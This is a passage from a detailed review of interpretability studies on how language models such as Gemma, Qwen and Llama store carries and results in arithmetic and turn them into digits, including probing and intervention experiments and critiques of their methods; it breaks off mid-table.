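Juan and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that retrieve the number. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) traced a similar delayed effect to a single head in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They asked the model to pick any integer from 1 to 30, and it picked 17. When they changed the activity of one neuron in layer 29 just before the answer, it picked 15. Both answers begin with 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that 1, so the effect on the second digit had to pass through the cache.

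They then exchanged cache entries between the edited and unedited runs. The entries from layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the change in preference between 7 and 5. Exchanging only the values had about four times the effect of exchanging only the keys, which suggests that the edit mainly changed the information attention retrieved. Within layer 33, head 26 accounted for about 36% of the original effect.

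The MLPs in the last two layers also influenced the result. Head 26 had nearly the same immediate effect on the scores of 7 and 5 as the other 31 heads in its layer combined, but by the end of the network its effect was 4.5 times as large as theirs. Holding the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed removed almost all of this difference. Studying only what attention retrieves would therefore miss part of the conversion.

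Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 18 in which an edit had changed the most likely answer. Before the edit, the model had been nearly undecided between 17 and 15. With a different wording, the edit still had a delayed effect, but the model continued to answer 17. The experiment shows that in another model, an edit can affect the second digit through the cache, though the prompt required no sum and the edit did not replace one stored number with another.

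### Periodic directions that carry little of the effect

Like GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 12B has periodic features for the result. The states begin to form a circle ordered by last digit at layer 35, and the circle is clear by layer 38. However, these features account for little of the model's behaviour under intervention. For both Gemma 4 12B and Llama-3.1-8B, Juan and colleagues ranked the directions of the causal subspace by how closely they align with the periodic features and swapped only some of them.

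| | Gemma 4 12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the causal subspace | 22 | 16 |
| Effect recovered by the 11 most periodic directions | 23% | 84% |
| Effect recovered by the remaining directions | 7% | little |
| Average squared cosine of those 11 with the periodic features | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Steering along periodic features makes the intended number most likely | about 5% | 52% |

In Gemma, swapping each half of the subspace separately recovers a total of 30% of the effect, while swapping both together recovers all of it. The two halves apparently have to represent the same number. Writing two correct digits may also require both kinds of direction, in which case swapping one half would score nothing on many problems because only complete answers count.

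The result is a serious problem for any account in which Gemma's later layers simply read the number from circles. Steering along the circle barely works, so the clear periodic pattern is only weak evidence that those layers use it, as with the LSTM of Fu and colleagues.

The contrast with Llama-3.1-8B (23% against 84%) is less clear-cut than it looks. Eleven directions are half of Gemma's subspace but more than two thirds of Llama's. The "most periodic" directions are also far from purely periodic in either model. Squared cosines of 13.1% and 2.6% correspond to angles of about 69° and 81° from the periodic features. So although the directions closest to the periodic features carry most of the effect in Llama, much of it could come from the non-periodic part of those directions.

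Another result suggests that circles still describe part of how Gemma arranges numbers. Juan and colleagues used only text addition to fit a single orthogonal matrix G, meant to move the point for any number y to the point for y + 1. For numbers left out of the fit, the moved point was nearest to the point for the correct next number in 65% to 70% of cases, across all four combinations of format and operation.

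An orthogonal matrix rotates vectors in separate planes, apart from possible reflections. If G worked perfectly, counting upwards would therefore move the state around several circles at fixed speeds, as on a helix without its linear direction. But G became less accurate over several steps, and applying it inside the model produced the complete next number only 9.5% of the time. The arrangement is at best roughly periodic, and the model depends on details that the circles leave out.

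Layer 43 may also be too late to find clean periodic features. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum fits the MLP outputs less well once the model begins to turn the sum into token scores. But Juan and colleagues tried steering Gemma at earlier layers and other positions and got no better results.

### A whole number or only the next digit?

Juan and colleagues conclude that Gemma stores the complete answer and then reads out its digits one at a time. Their result is also compatible with one-digit lookahead, because two-digit answers cannot distinguish the two. Once the model has written the 5 of 52, only the 2 remains, so a stored 52 and a stored 2 would have the same effect on what it writes.

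The hidden directions contain more than the last digit. There are only ten possible last digits, so reading that digit perfectly would identify at most half of the 20 test numbers on average. The actual share identified was 75.5%, which requires some information about the tens.

It is less certain whether the model uses this information. The mixed edit reached 87% of a single donor's accuracy when the donors shared their first digit (69.2% versus 79.9%), but only 69% when their first digits differed (51.6% versus 74.5%). If later layers used only the last digit from the hidden directions, the hidden donor's first digit should not matter. The drop may mean that these layers use the whole number, in which case a hidden 67 is a poor match for a first digit of 5. But it could also occur if the direction for a last digit depends on the digit before it, as in Llama-3-8B.

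Longer answers would be a better test. With 523 in the readout directions and 527 in the hidden ones, the model would have to keep the 7 for two steps before writing it. If it stored only the next digit, the edited 7 would not last that long, and the model would have to recompute the last digit from the operands.

The word "reserve" also suggests that the model stores the number specifically for later use. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens? (2024)* calls this pre-caching and distinguishes it from "breadcrumbs", information that the model computes for the current token and that happens to help with later ones. Addition can produce breadcrumbs because the first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the units, which also determine the last digit.

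Baeumel and colleagues saw something like this in their small models. After they retrained the models to write the hundreds digit first, probes could partly recover the next digit before the model had written anything. Probe accuracy for that next digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read numbers one digit at a time, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read whole numbers.

Evidence from Gemma 2 is consistent with this. According to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors (2026)*, features that developed to help with later tokens contributed less to predicting those tokens than features that served the current one. That work used ordinary text, where the next few words are rarely as fixed as the second digit of a sum.

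The results of a simple copying task are harder to explain by carries. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 prompts such as "Repeat this number: 43 =" and examined the same hidden directions. These contained the complete number in much the same arrangement as for sums, even though the model does not need the 3 to write the 4. With one example per number, a fitted rotation from copying to arithmetic identified unseen numbers in 65.1% of cases, compared with 57.9% between different arithmetic tasks. But without a fitted rotation, the distances between numbers matched less well for copying than for arithmetic.

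The hidden directions therefore seem to hold a number that the model is about to write, whether or not it had to calculate it. Carries cannot be the only reason the directions hold the last digit. The last digit could still be a by-product of something else. For example, attention might copy 43 as a unit because the model can't easily retrieve the 4 alone. Juan and colleagues did not edit the hidden directions in the copying task, so it is also unknown whether the model uses them in that task.

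### Does Gemma rely on these directions in ordinary use?

A successful swap can give a false impression of how a model works. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit sums, using an alignment search slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found one that passed the usual test, since swapping it between problems changed the tens digit as a carry should.

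But the search had joined two unrelated directions at layer 20. The first separated problems with a carry from problems without one. Moving the state along the second raised or lowered the answer by 10. In normal use, the state's position along the first direction did not determine its position along the second. When Sutter and colleagues deleted both directions from the state, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as small a drop as one would expect if the model did not depend on them.

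Juan and colleagues used plain rotations, which did not find a convincing carry variable in Llama. That makes a false result less likely but does not rule it out, because Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce false variables under stricter conditions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a swap works through a pathway that is normally inactive. One of its tests repeats the swap without the part of the subspace that is disconnected from the output. For Gemma's hidden directions, this would mean keeping only the part that the layers after 43 can read.

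The training objective is also a concern, because Juan and colleagues trained their subspaces with cross-entropy, which rewards ever greater confidence in the donor's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying subspaces trained this way had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the places they tested inside the network, including some where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of this excess passed through attention, the same route by which Gemma's hidden number reaches the second digit. Copying the complete layer-43 state from a problem with the answer 57 and measuring the effect on the second digit would give a baseline for the delayed effect.

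Two results make it unlikely that the swap works only by pushing the model into an unusual state. The swap changes the digit scores at the second step in nearly the same direction as a real change of answer does. The second digit also tends to follow whichever number the hidden directions contain, even an unrelated one.

The evidence doesn't include a test of whether the model needs the thirteen hidden directions. One could erase them during ordinary sums and see whether the model still writes the second digit correctly. If it failed mainly on that digit, that would be good evidence that it normally relies on these directions. Success would be harder to interpret, because the operands remain in the cache and the model could use them to recompute the digit.

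## Qwen3-4B: a continuous carry rounded to a digit

The experiments on Gemma 4 12B used only problems that the model solves. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3-4B sums that it usually gets wrong, to find out how the last step before a written digit fails. They propose that the model estimates the carry into each column as a continuous value, such as 1.51, and then rounds it down. If the true value is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can make the carry wrong and put the digit off by one.

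### Sums of three ten-digit numbers

Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, had to answer without writing out any steps. On a held-out tenth of the problems, it got 86.3% of the digits right but only 28.1% of the complete sums.

The researchers recorded the model's state at each digit, after the last of its 36 layers and just before the unembedding. They stopped at the first wrong digit, so the digits before every recorded state are correct. Much of their analysis concerns the fifth digit, and they chose problems in which carries of 0, 1 and 2 into that digit were equally common.

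### The carry before rounding

Wen and colleagues define the carry potential of a column as

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the column sum (the sum of the operands' digits) one place to the right, r₂ the column sum two places to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry.

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. At the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

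The digits of Φ after the decimal point, 51, are the digits the model has yet to write. So Φ is just below a whole number when those digits begin with 9, and just above a whole number when they begin with 0.

One of the paper's examples uses twelve-digit numbers:

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060.

The model printed 1,315,289,000,060. Its first mistake is in the millions column, where 7 + 9 + 2 = 18 and Φ is 0.899. The carry into the column should be 0 and the digit 8, but the model wrote 9, as if Φ had reached 1. The zeros it wrote next brought the total closer to the right answer, as later digits did when other models wrongly started 246+155 with a 3.

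### Ten clusters and the paths between them

Wen and colleagues plotted the states at the fifth digit with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane, keeping neighbours close where possible. The states form ten clusters, one around the unembedding row of each digit. Each cluster separates into three layers, for carries of 0, 1 and 2.

States with the same column sum form a path from one cluster to the next. If the column sum ends in 3, for example, the path starts in the cluster for 3 (no carry), passes through the cluster for 4 (a carry of 1) and ends in the cluster for 5 (a carry of 2). Correct answers lie mostly near the middle of a layer, and errors lie mostly in the sparse regions between clusters. When the model writes 5 instead of 4, the state is typically between the cluster for 4 with a carry of 1 and the cluster for 5 with a carry of 2.

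The layers alone are weak evidence that the state contains a carry, because a state that held only the output digit and the column sum would show the same layers. Within one cluster, the carry and the last digit of the column sum determine each other. For example, an output digit of 4 with a carry of 1 always comes from a column sum ending in 3.

Positions along a path are more informative because the column sum is constant along it. For column sums ending in 3, Wen and colleagues measured how far each state was from the average state for a 4 with a carry of 1. The distance was smallest in the middle of the range of Φ and grew towards both ends. States with a Φ of 1.9 therefore tend to be nearer to the next cluster than states with a Φ of 1.5, although both have a carry of 1.

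### The noisy rounding model

Wen and colleagues describe the errors with a simple formula. The model's estimate of the carry potential is Φ + ε, where ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and it uses

carry = floor(Φ + ε).

If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second those that are too large. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors has σ ≈ 0.05, which gives these rates:

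| Φ | Distance from the nearest whole number | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | 34% |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 1.90 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.003% |
| 1.51 | 0.49 | practically 0 |

An error of 0.05 in Φ is half a unit in the next digit. A model with this much noise would be able to estimate the digit after the one it is writing fairly well, but would have little information about later digits.

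The measured error rate has the predicted shape, rising steeply near 1 and 2 and reaching its lowest point about halfway between whole numbers. Counting only off-by-one errors, the formula fits it with an R² of 0.80. The first and last digits don't follow the pattern. This is expected for the last digit, because the units column receives no carry.

The fitted noise rises to 0.12 with four operands and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula predicts errors in 4.6% of cases even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention has to combine more information when there are more operands, but did not test this. They found similar curves in Gemma-3-4B on the original task (σ ≈ 0.07) and in Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.05), with an R² of about 0.7.

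Larger commercial models also make errors near this threshold. *AI-rithmetic* calls a carry close if the column to the right, including its own carry, adds up to 9 or 10, which corresponds to a Φ from 0.9 up to 1.1. The study examined the first wrong digit in sums of two numbers by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and five other systems. Two combinations stood out: a digit one too large next to a total of 9, and a digit one too small next to a total of 10. Noisy rounding would produce errors on both sides of the threshold, whereas dropping carries would only make digits too small.

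### Does the noise explain how many errors there are?

The fitted noise also implies an overall error rate, which one can compare with the model's accuracy. For random operands, δ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average error rate per digit is

2σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8σ.

With σ = 0.05, the predicted error rate is 4% per digit. A sum of three ten-digit numbers has about ten digits that can receive a carry, and 0.96¹⁰ is 0.66, so Qwen3-4B should get about two thirds of the sums right. But it got 28.1% right, which corresponds to an error rate of about 12% per digit.

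| Model | Fitted σ | Complete sums right, as implied by σ | Complete sums actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 66% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.07 | 56% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (12 digits) | 0.05 | 61% | 56.3% |

The formula accounts for nearly all the errors of Qwen3-8B but only about a third of those of Qwen3-4B. Other kinds of error cannot explain the rest, because 93% of Qwen3-4B's errors at the fifth digit were off by one. Perhaps the noise varies between columns, or large deviations are more common than in a bell curve. One-digit lookahead, the guessing rule that Baeumel and colleagues proposed, would produce errors on 10% of digits here, which is closer to the total error rate. However, it would spread them almost evenly between about 0.9 and 1.1 instead of concentrating them in a narrow peak.

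### Correcting a digit from the column sum and the carry

If a wrong digit comes from faulty rounding, the final state may still contain enough information to correct it. Other probes can also detect arithmetic errors in hidden states, but Wen and colleagues based theirs on the two parts of the addition. One small network estimates the last digit of the column sum, r̂, and another estimates the carry potential, Φ̂. The procedure then has three steps:

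1. Round down every value within a tolerance t of Φ̂ to get the plausible carries.
2. Accept the model's digit if it equals (r̂ + c) mod 10 for some plausible carry c.
3. Otherwise, replace it with (r̂ + floor(Φ̂)) mod 10.

For the hundreds digit of 651, r̂ should be 5 and Φ̂ about 1.51. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only plausible carry is 1, so the check would change a 7 to a 6. If Φ̂ were 1.95, carries of 1 and 2 would both be plausible, and the check would accept either a 6 or a 7.

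With this tolerance, the check corrected 30.5% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and left 98.1% of the right ones unchanged. The table compares the check with a simpler method that always replaces the model's digit with the output of a probe trained to predict the correct one.

| Model | Digits right, before and after the check | Complete sums right, before and after the check | Complete sums right with the simpler probe |
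|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% → 89.6% | 28.1% → 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.9% → 84.9% | 31.7% → 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (12 digits) | 93.3% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 57.1% | 64.4% |

Without the tolerance, the check corrected more of Qwen3-4B's errors (44.4%) but also changed so many correct digits that only 23.2% of the complete sums were right.

Wen and colleagues consider these gains causal evidence for their account. The gains show that the final state often contains enough information to correct the digit, but they are weaker evidence of how the error arose. At the fifth digit, the check corrected 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 other errors (25%), so it does not work especially well on the errors that a wrong carry would cause.

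The tolerance also keeps the check from correcting most of the errors that the rounding model predicts. With σ = 0.05, about 98% of them should occur when Φ is within 0.1 of a whole number. If the probe measured Φ exactly, the check would accept both neighbouring digits in those cases and leave the error in place. The errors it does correct must therefore occur when Φ is farther from a whole number, or when the probe's estimate happens to be off in a helpful direction.

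Wen and colleagues also tested replacing one of the two estimates with its true value, with no tolerance. Using the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it to 90.5%. The probes therefore recover the column sum more reliably than the carry. This fits the idea that the carry is the model's weak point, although a probe's inaccuracy is only weak evidence for that.

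### Are the paths an artefact of the map?

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* warns that UMAP and a similar method, t-SNE, can exaggerate the differences between clusters and suggest trajectories that do not exist. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend the use of maps made with these methods for biological data. They agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but show that the maps can still give useful information about neighbourhoods and classes.

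Wen and colleagues repeated their map with t-SNE and found the same clusters and layers. This is a limited check, because t-SNE has the same weaknesses as UMAP. Principal component analysis, a linear method, showed the ten clusters but not the layers or paths, though its two components accounted for only 18% of the variation.

As a better control, the researchers measured the distances between states in all 2,560 dimensions, without a map, for column sums with each of the ten possible last digits. The distances again followed Φ, except for column sums ending in 8 or 9, whose paths would have to cross from the digit 9 to the digit 0. The ordering by Φ is therefore not an artefact of UMAP.

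The model confuses 9 with 0 less easily than it confuses 3 with 4. If noise affected only the carry, a column sum of 9 should produce the first error as easily as a column sum of 3 produces the second. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the large distance between 9 and 0 in the model's final layer. Another possible reason is that the model has already written the previous digit, which depends on whether this column reaches 10. If it chose that digit for a total of 9, writing 0 next would be inconsistent.

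The paths may also be a sign of imperfect learning. In a small transformer trained only on addition, Wen and colleagues found paths between clusters and the same error pattern while training was incomplete. After full training, the clusters were more isolated.

### Is the column sum always right?

The account assumes that the model adds the digits in each column correctly, so an off-by-one error must come from the carry. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained a probe to identify the exact column sum, from 0 to 27, and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The probe was correct 89.4% of the time.

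That supports the assumption for most errors, but there may be exceptions. The probe failed in 10.6% of all cases, and if the model answered wrongly in all of them, the probe would have missed the column sum in about 21% of the model's errors. The researchers plotted these cases separately and found them scattered across the map instead of lying between neighbouring clusters, which suggests a different kind of mistake.

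Satariyan and colleagues point out another possible source of off-by-one errors. In a model that arranges digits on a circle, a slightly wrong angle produces a neighbouring digit even if the carry is correct. The error curve is the best evidence that neither alternative is the main cause. Φ depends only on the columns to the right, so neither a wrong column sum nor a wrong digit angle should become more common when Φ is close to a whole number.

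### Before the final layer

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues pushed states along the path for column sums ending in 3. They took the direction from the average state for a 4 with a carry of 1 to the average state for a 5 with a carry of 2, and added multiples of it to individual states in the final layer. The table shows the size of the push that changed the output in each of four examples.

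| Correct digit | Digit written | Φ | Push that changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

The two wrong answers changed after smaller pushes than the two correct ones, as the account predicts. But any direction from states that produce a 4 to states that produce a 5 should favour the 5 at this layer, whatever the direction represents. For the same reason, Satariyan and colleagues treat their interventions after the last layer only as a sanity check.

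This problem affects the whole geometric argument. Suppose the model assigned a probability to each possible carry, such as 70% to a carry of 1 and 30% to a carry of 2. Its final state would then lie between two digit clusters, closest to the middle when Φ was hardest to round. The position along a path could therefore reflect how the model splits probability between two digits, not an unrounded, continuous carry.

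Evidence from earlier layers could distinguish these possibilities. Wen and colleagues trained probes at every layer. Up to layer 23, the probes could barely read the column sum or the correct digit. At layer 24, accuracy jumped for both, and the estimate of Φ improved. The logit lens could hardly identify the digit until about layer 30. This gap suggests that the model holds the result for about six layers in a form the unembedding cannot yet use, and then converts it.

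Attention outputs gained information about the carry in sharper steps than MLP outputs did, so attention may supply the carry first. However, the researchers did not intervene in layers 24 to 29, and the probes do not show whether the model uses a continuous carry there or which layer rounds it.

Results from another model call for caution. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its later training. Probes could read carries from the model's hidden states, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the digits correctly. Dalton then used a learned subspace to try to change a single carry in 64 pairs of problems where only one digit of the answer should change. The model gave the complete predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at an early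 checkpoint and 12.5% at the final one. Copying whole states at layer 27 never worked, but Olmo was writing out its working in that test, so it may have used carry information from elsewhere in the text. Dalton also notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

Multiplication also involves carries, so Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested in *Close enough?* whether the same formula predicts multiplication errors. They calculated Φ for every product of two two-digit numbers, using column sums of digit products. In Qwen3.5-2B, the errors did not concentrate near whole-number values of Φ. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere.

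Over a larger set of products, the model wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the correct parity (odd or even). Random wrong digits would have the correct parity 44.4% of the time. A carry that is off by one always flips the tens digit's parity, so such carries can explain at most 7.3% of these errors. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B.

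Off-by-one errors were common only in the highest columns, where they made up 64% of wrong ten-thousands digits and 85% of wrong hundred-thousands digits. In the small multiplication model of Satariyan and colleagues, which does track carries, almost all remaining errors were off by one. Qwen3.5-2B may not multiply column by column, in which case Φ would not correspond to anything it computes.

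## Hidden states that hold a better number than the model prints

When a model prints a wrong number, it may have computed the wrong result, or computed the right one and lost it on the way to the output. Only the second would be a failure to convert the number into digits. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes held a correct sum when it named the wrong month, and Wen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B's final state to correct some of its carries. Other studies report that models often hold a better number than they print. Most of these studies rely on probes, so they have to show that the model held the number and that the probe did not compute it.

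### The right hundreds digit behind a wrong one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which writes one digit per token. The model made 3,329 errors in 319,972 sums below 1,000. All but one had a wrong hundreds digit, 66% had a wrong tens digit and 16% had a wrong units digit. Nearly every error therefore begins with the first digit, which the model has to write before the columns that might produce a carry.

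The researchers put together 800 sums, about half of them wrong, and trained probes on the state at the = sign. One set of probes had to predict the hundreds digit that the model was about to print, and another the correct one. The simplest successful probe projects the state h onto two directions and converts the angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), digit = 10θ / 2π.

In the last four or five of the 26 layers, this probe and two more flexible ones recovered the printed digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe given only the printed digit would get the correct one in just half the cases, so the state must contain information about the correct digit beyond what the printed digit reveals. Error detectors predicted whether the model would be right with 90% to 95% accuracy. Results were similar in Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion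 parameters.

The extra information may be only a sign that the sum is difficult. Baeumel and colleagues found that related models make their errors where the tens digits add up to 9. If all of Gemma's errors are of this kind, the sample would contain 400 wrong answers and about 40 right ones with this property, because about 10% of random sums have such tens digits. A detector that checked only whether the tens digits add up to 9 would be right in 760 of 800 cases, or 95%. In these 440 sums, a probe could also pick the model's second choice for the hundreds digit and be right about 91% of the time. In a random sample of sums whose tens digits add up to 9, the same strategy would fail about 90% of the time, because the model gets most of them right. Testing the probes on such a random sample would show whether they use any other information.

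Sun and colleagues considered another objection, that the probes might add the operands themselves. At layer 5, the probes could already recover each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could recover the sum only in much later layers. Probes that did all of the addition should have recovered the sum as soon as the operands were available, so it is unlikely that they did. They could still have done the last step, for example by combining a column sum with a carry that the model had computed separately. The researchers conclude only that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the result.

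They also used a detector on arithmetic steps, such as 123+456=, in written solutions to word problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When they told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, it corrected at most 11.8% of the errors, or about 21. The model recomputes the step when it redoes it, so these corrections don't show that its hidden states held the right number the first time.

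### Following a result through the layers

Štefánik and colleagues looked for complete results, using prompts such as "The result of x₁ + x₂ is" and all four basic operations. Their probe gives every number from 0 to 999 a score made of sine waves:

score(n) = Σ_j a_j · sin(φ_j + f_j n) · (w_j · h).

Training sets the amplitude a_j, phase φ_j and frequency f_j of each wave, and the direction w_j that determines how much of the wave the state h contains. Each layer had its own probe, trained to find the correct result regardless of what the model then printed. For Llama 3.2 3B, the table shows how often at least one layer's probe found it.

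| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers for which some layer's probe gave the correct result | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Right answers for which no layer's probe gave it | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

Counting a success at any layer is generous, because the model has 28 layers and nobody could tell which one to trust without knowing the answer. If each probe were right by luck 3% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be right in 57% of cases. The layers are far from independent, so luck probably explains less than this, but the figures are still upper estimates. The subtraction figure also rests on few errors, since the model got 99.8% of subtractions right. For division, the paper gives the model's accuracy as 5.9%, the same number as in the table's last row, so one of the two may be a misprint.

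Multiplication is the most informative case, with an accuracy of 90.4%. In nearly three quarters of the errors, no probe found the right product at any layer. But the probes missed about a quarter of the products that the model printed correctly. If they miss hidden products at the same rate, the right product was present at some layer in about 36% of the errors. On this evidence, most multiplication errors arise because the model never computed the right product.

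Some layers seemed to damage a correct result that a probe had found in the previous layer. Štefánik and colleagues removed such layers one at a time, and accuracy rose in four of six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. But a layer this early is very unlikely to be where the model converts a finished product into a token, and they note that probes rarely find correct results in the lower layers.

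They also steered the model in cases where it had answered wrongly. For every number y, they constructed a vector e_y that the probe reads as y, and mixed it into the state:

h' = αh + (1 − α)e_y.

With y set to the correct answer, this edit repaired up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors across three models, using the best α for each layer. The later layers can therefore use this wave pattern. But because the researchers supplied the correct answer, the repairs don't show that the model already had it. They suggest instead that the number the later layers normally receive was probably the problem, since those layers print the right token when given a good one. One could test for a loss at readout by setting y to whatever the probe finds in the unedited state and checking whether accuracy improves.

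### Is 5.7 × 10² larger than 580?

Yuchi and colleagues compared models' answers with what linear probes can recover from their hidden states, using questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Models of seven to eight billion parameters always answered correctly when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation and one solved example, they got only 50% to 70% right. A linear probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the question got 93.5% to 98.9% right.

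The magnitude probes described earlier are too imprecise to compare close numbers. For four of the seven models, the direct classifier did much better than those probes on close pairs, so these models seem to have made some kind of comparison by the end of the question.

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B apparently didn't base their answers on the comparison. They almost always chose the second number, which was also the right choice in the solved example. When Yuchi and colleagues reversed the order in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first number. It was copying the position of the example's answer, so its score of 50.8% is little evidence of whether it could have used the comparison.

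The classifier also had the advantage of learning from 8,000 labelled comparisons, while the model saw one. Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same training set, which makes the test fairer. In one version, they also rewarded the model for making the comparison easier for a probe to read.

| Model | Classifier on hidden states | Stated, one example | Stated, after fine-tuning | Stated, after fine-tuning with the probe reward |
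|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average of all seven | 96.4% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

With equal training, the average gap shrinks from 39 points to about 5, so much of the original gap may come from the model failing to identify what the task requires. The probe reward removed over a third of the remaining errors on average, which suggests that a clearer internal comparison leads to better answers. But fine-tuning changes how the model computes, so these results can't establish what went wrong in the original model. Yuchi and colleagues did not alter any hidden state while a model was answering, so they did not test whether the model uses the comparison.

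The task also involves little conversion of an internal number into digits, because both numbers are already in the prompt and the model only has to choose which one to copy.

### How a probe can find the wrong quantity

In arithmetic, most intermediate quantities determine one another, so a probe for one can succeed by reading another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 23 × 17 = 391. The units digits multiply to 21, which determines both the answer's last digit, 1, and the carry, 2. A probe may therefore predict the carry perfectly even if the model represents only the 21.

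The researchers measured how common this is in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B, using 108 quantities such as operand digits, carries and column sums. At the = sign, 89% of combinations of quantity, model and layer were decodable, meaning that the average hidden state varied with the quantity more than expected by chance. The researchers then removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the geometric shape they had found, such as a helix, became clearer. It did in 19% of 1,330 tests. In the other 81%, they attribute the shape to a related quantity.

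Only 46 of Kumar and colleagues' 1,330 tests met all four criteria: the quantity was decodable, it had a clear shape, the shape did not come from a related quantity, and changing it affected the output. That count is probably too strict, because a last digit that depends entirely on the 21 is almost certain to fail the third criterion. Shapes that came from related quantities also affected the output about as often as the others. Kumar and colleagues used only problems that the models solved, so they do not show how often this problem affects probes of wrong answers.

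Some controls can narrow down what a probe has found. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes probes for the number of items in a list and three checks on them: shuffling the labels, leaving whole counts out of the training data, and training a matching probe on the number the model printed. A probe that passes the first two has not merely memorized its training examples, and the third shows how well the same method recovers the model's printed answer. None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information.

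### Extracting a digit of 453 in base 16

A small network provides a clear case of a decodable quantity that its output does not use in the expected way. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

floor(N / B^D) mod B.

With B = 10, this is the formula for a decimal digit. In base 16, the digits of 453 are 1, 12 and 5, since 453 = 1·256 + 12·16 + 5. The network writes each as a two-digit decimal number:

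| Position D | 16^D | 453 / 16^D | Rounded down | Remainder modulo 16, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 453 | 453 | 05 |
| 1 | 16 | 28.31 | 28 | 12 |
| 2 | 256 | 1.77 | 1 | 01 |

The networks correctly answered 99.83% of problems with combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. Linear probes seemed to show that the networks compute the columns of the table from left to right. The token for D comes last in the prompt, so its state can contain information about all three inputs. At this token, a probe recovered B^D perfectly after the earliest layer and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96 after layer 2. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D predicted the quotient with an R² of only 0.50.

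Probes could recover some of these quantities almost as well from untrained networks with random weights. This should raise doubts, because a network can evidently mix its inputs in ways that make a quotient easy to read without having learned to divide.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions use. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that these positions read at the token for D with those from a donor prompt that differed in one input. The table below shows example donors for the prompt N = 453, B = 16, D = 1, whose answer is 12. The last column gives the rates measured over all tests.

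| Donor prompt | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Donor's answer | Measured result |
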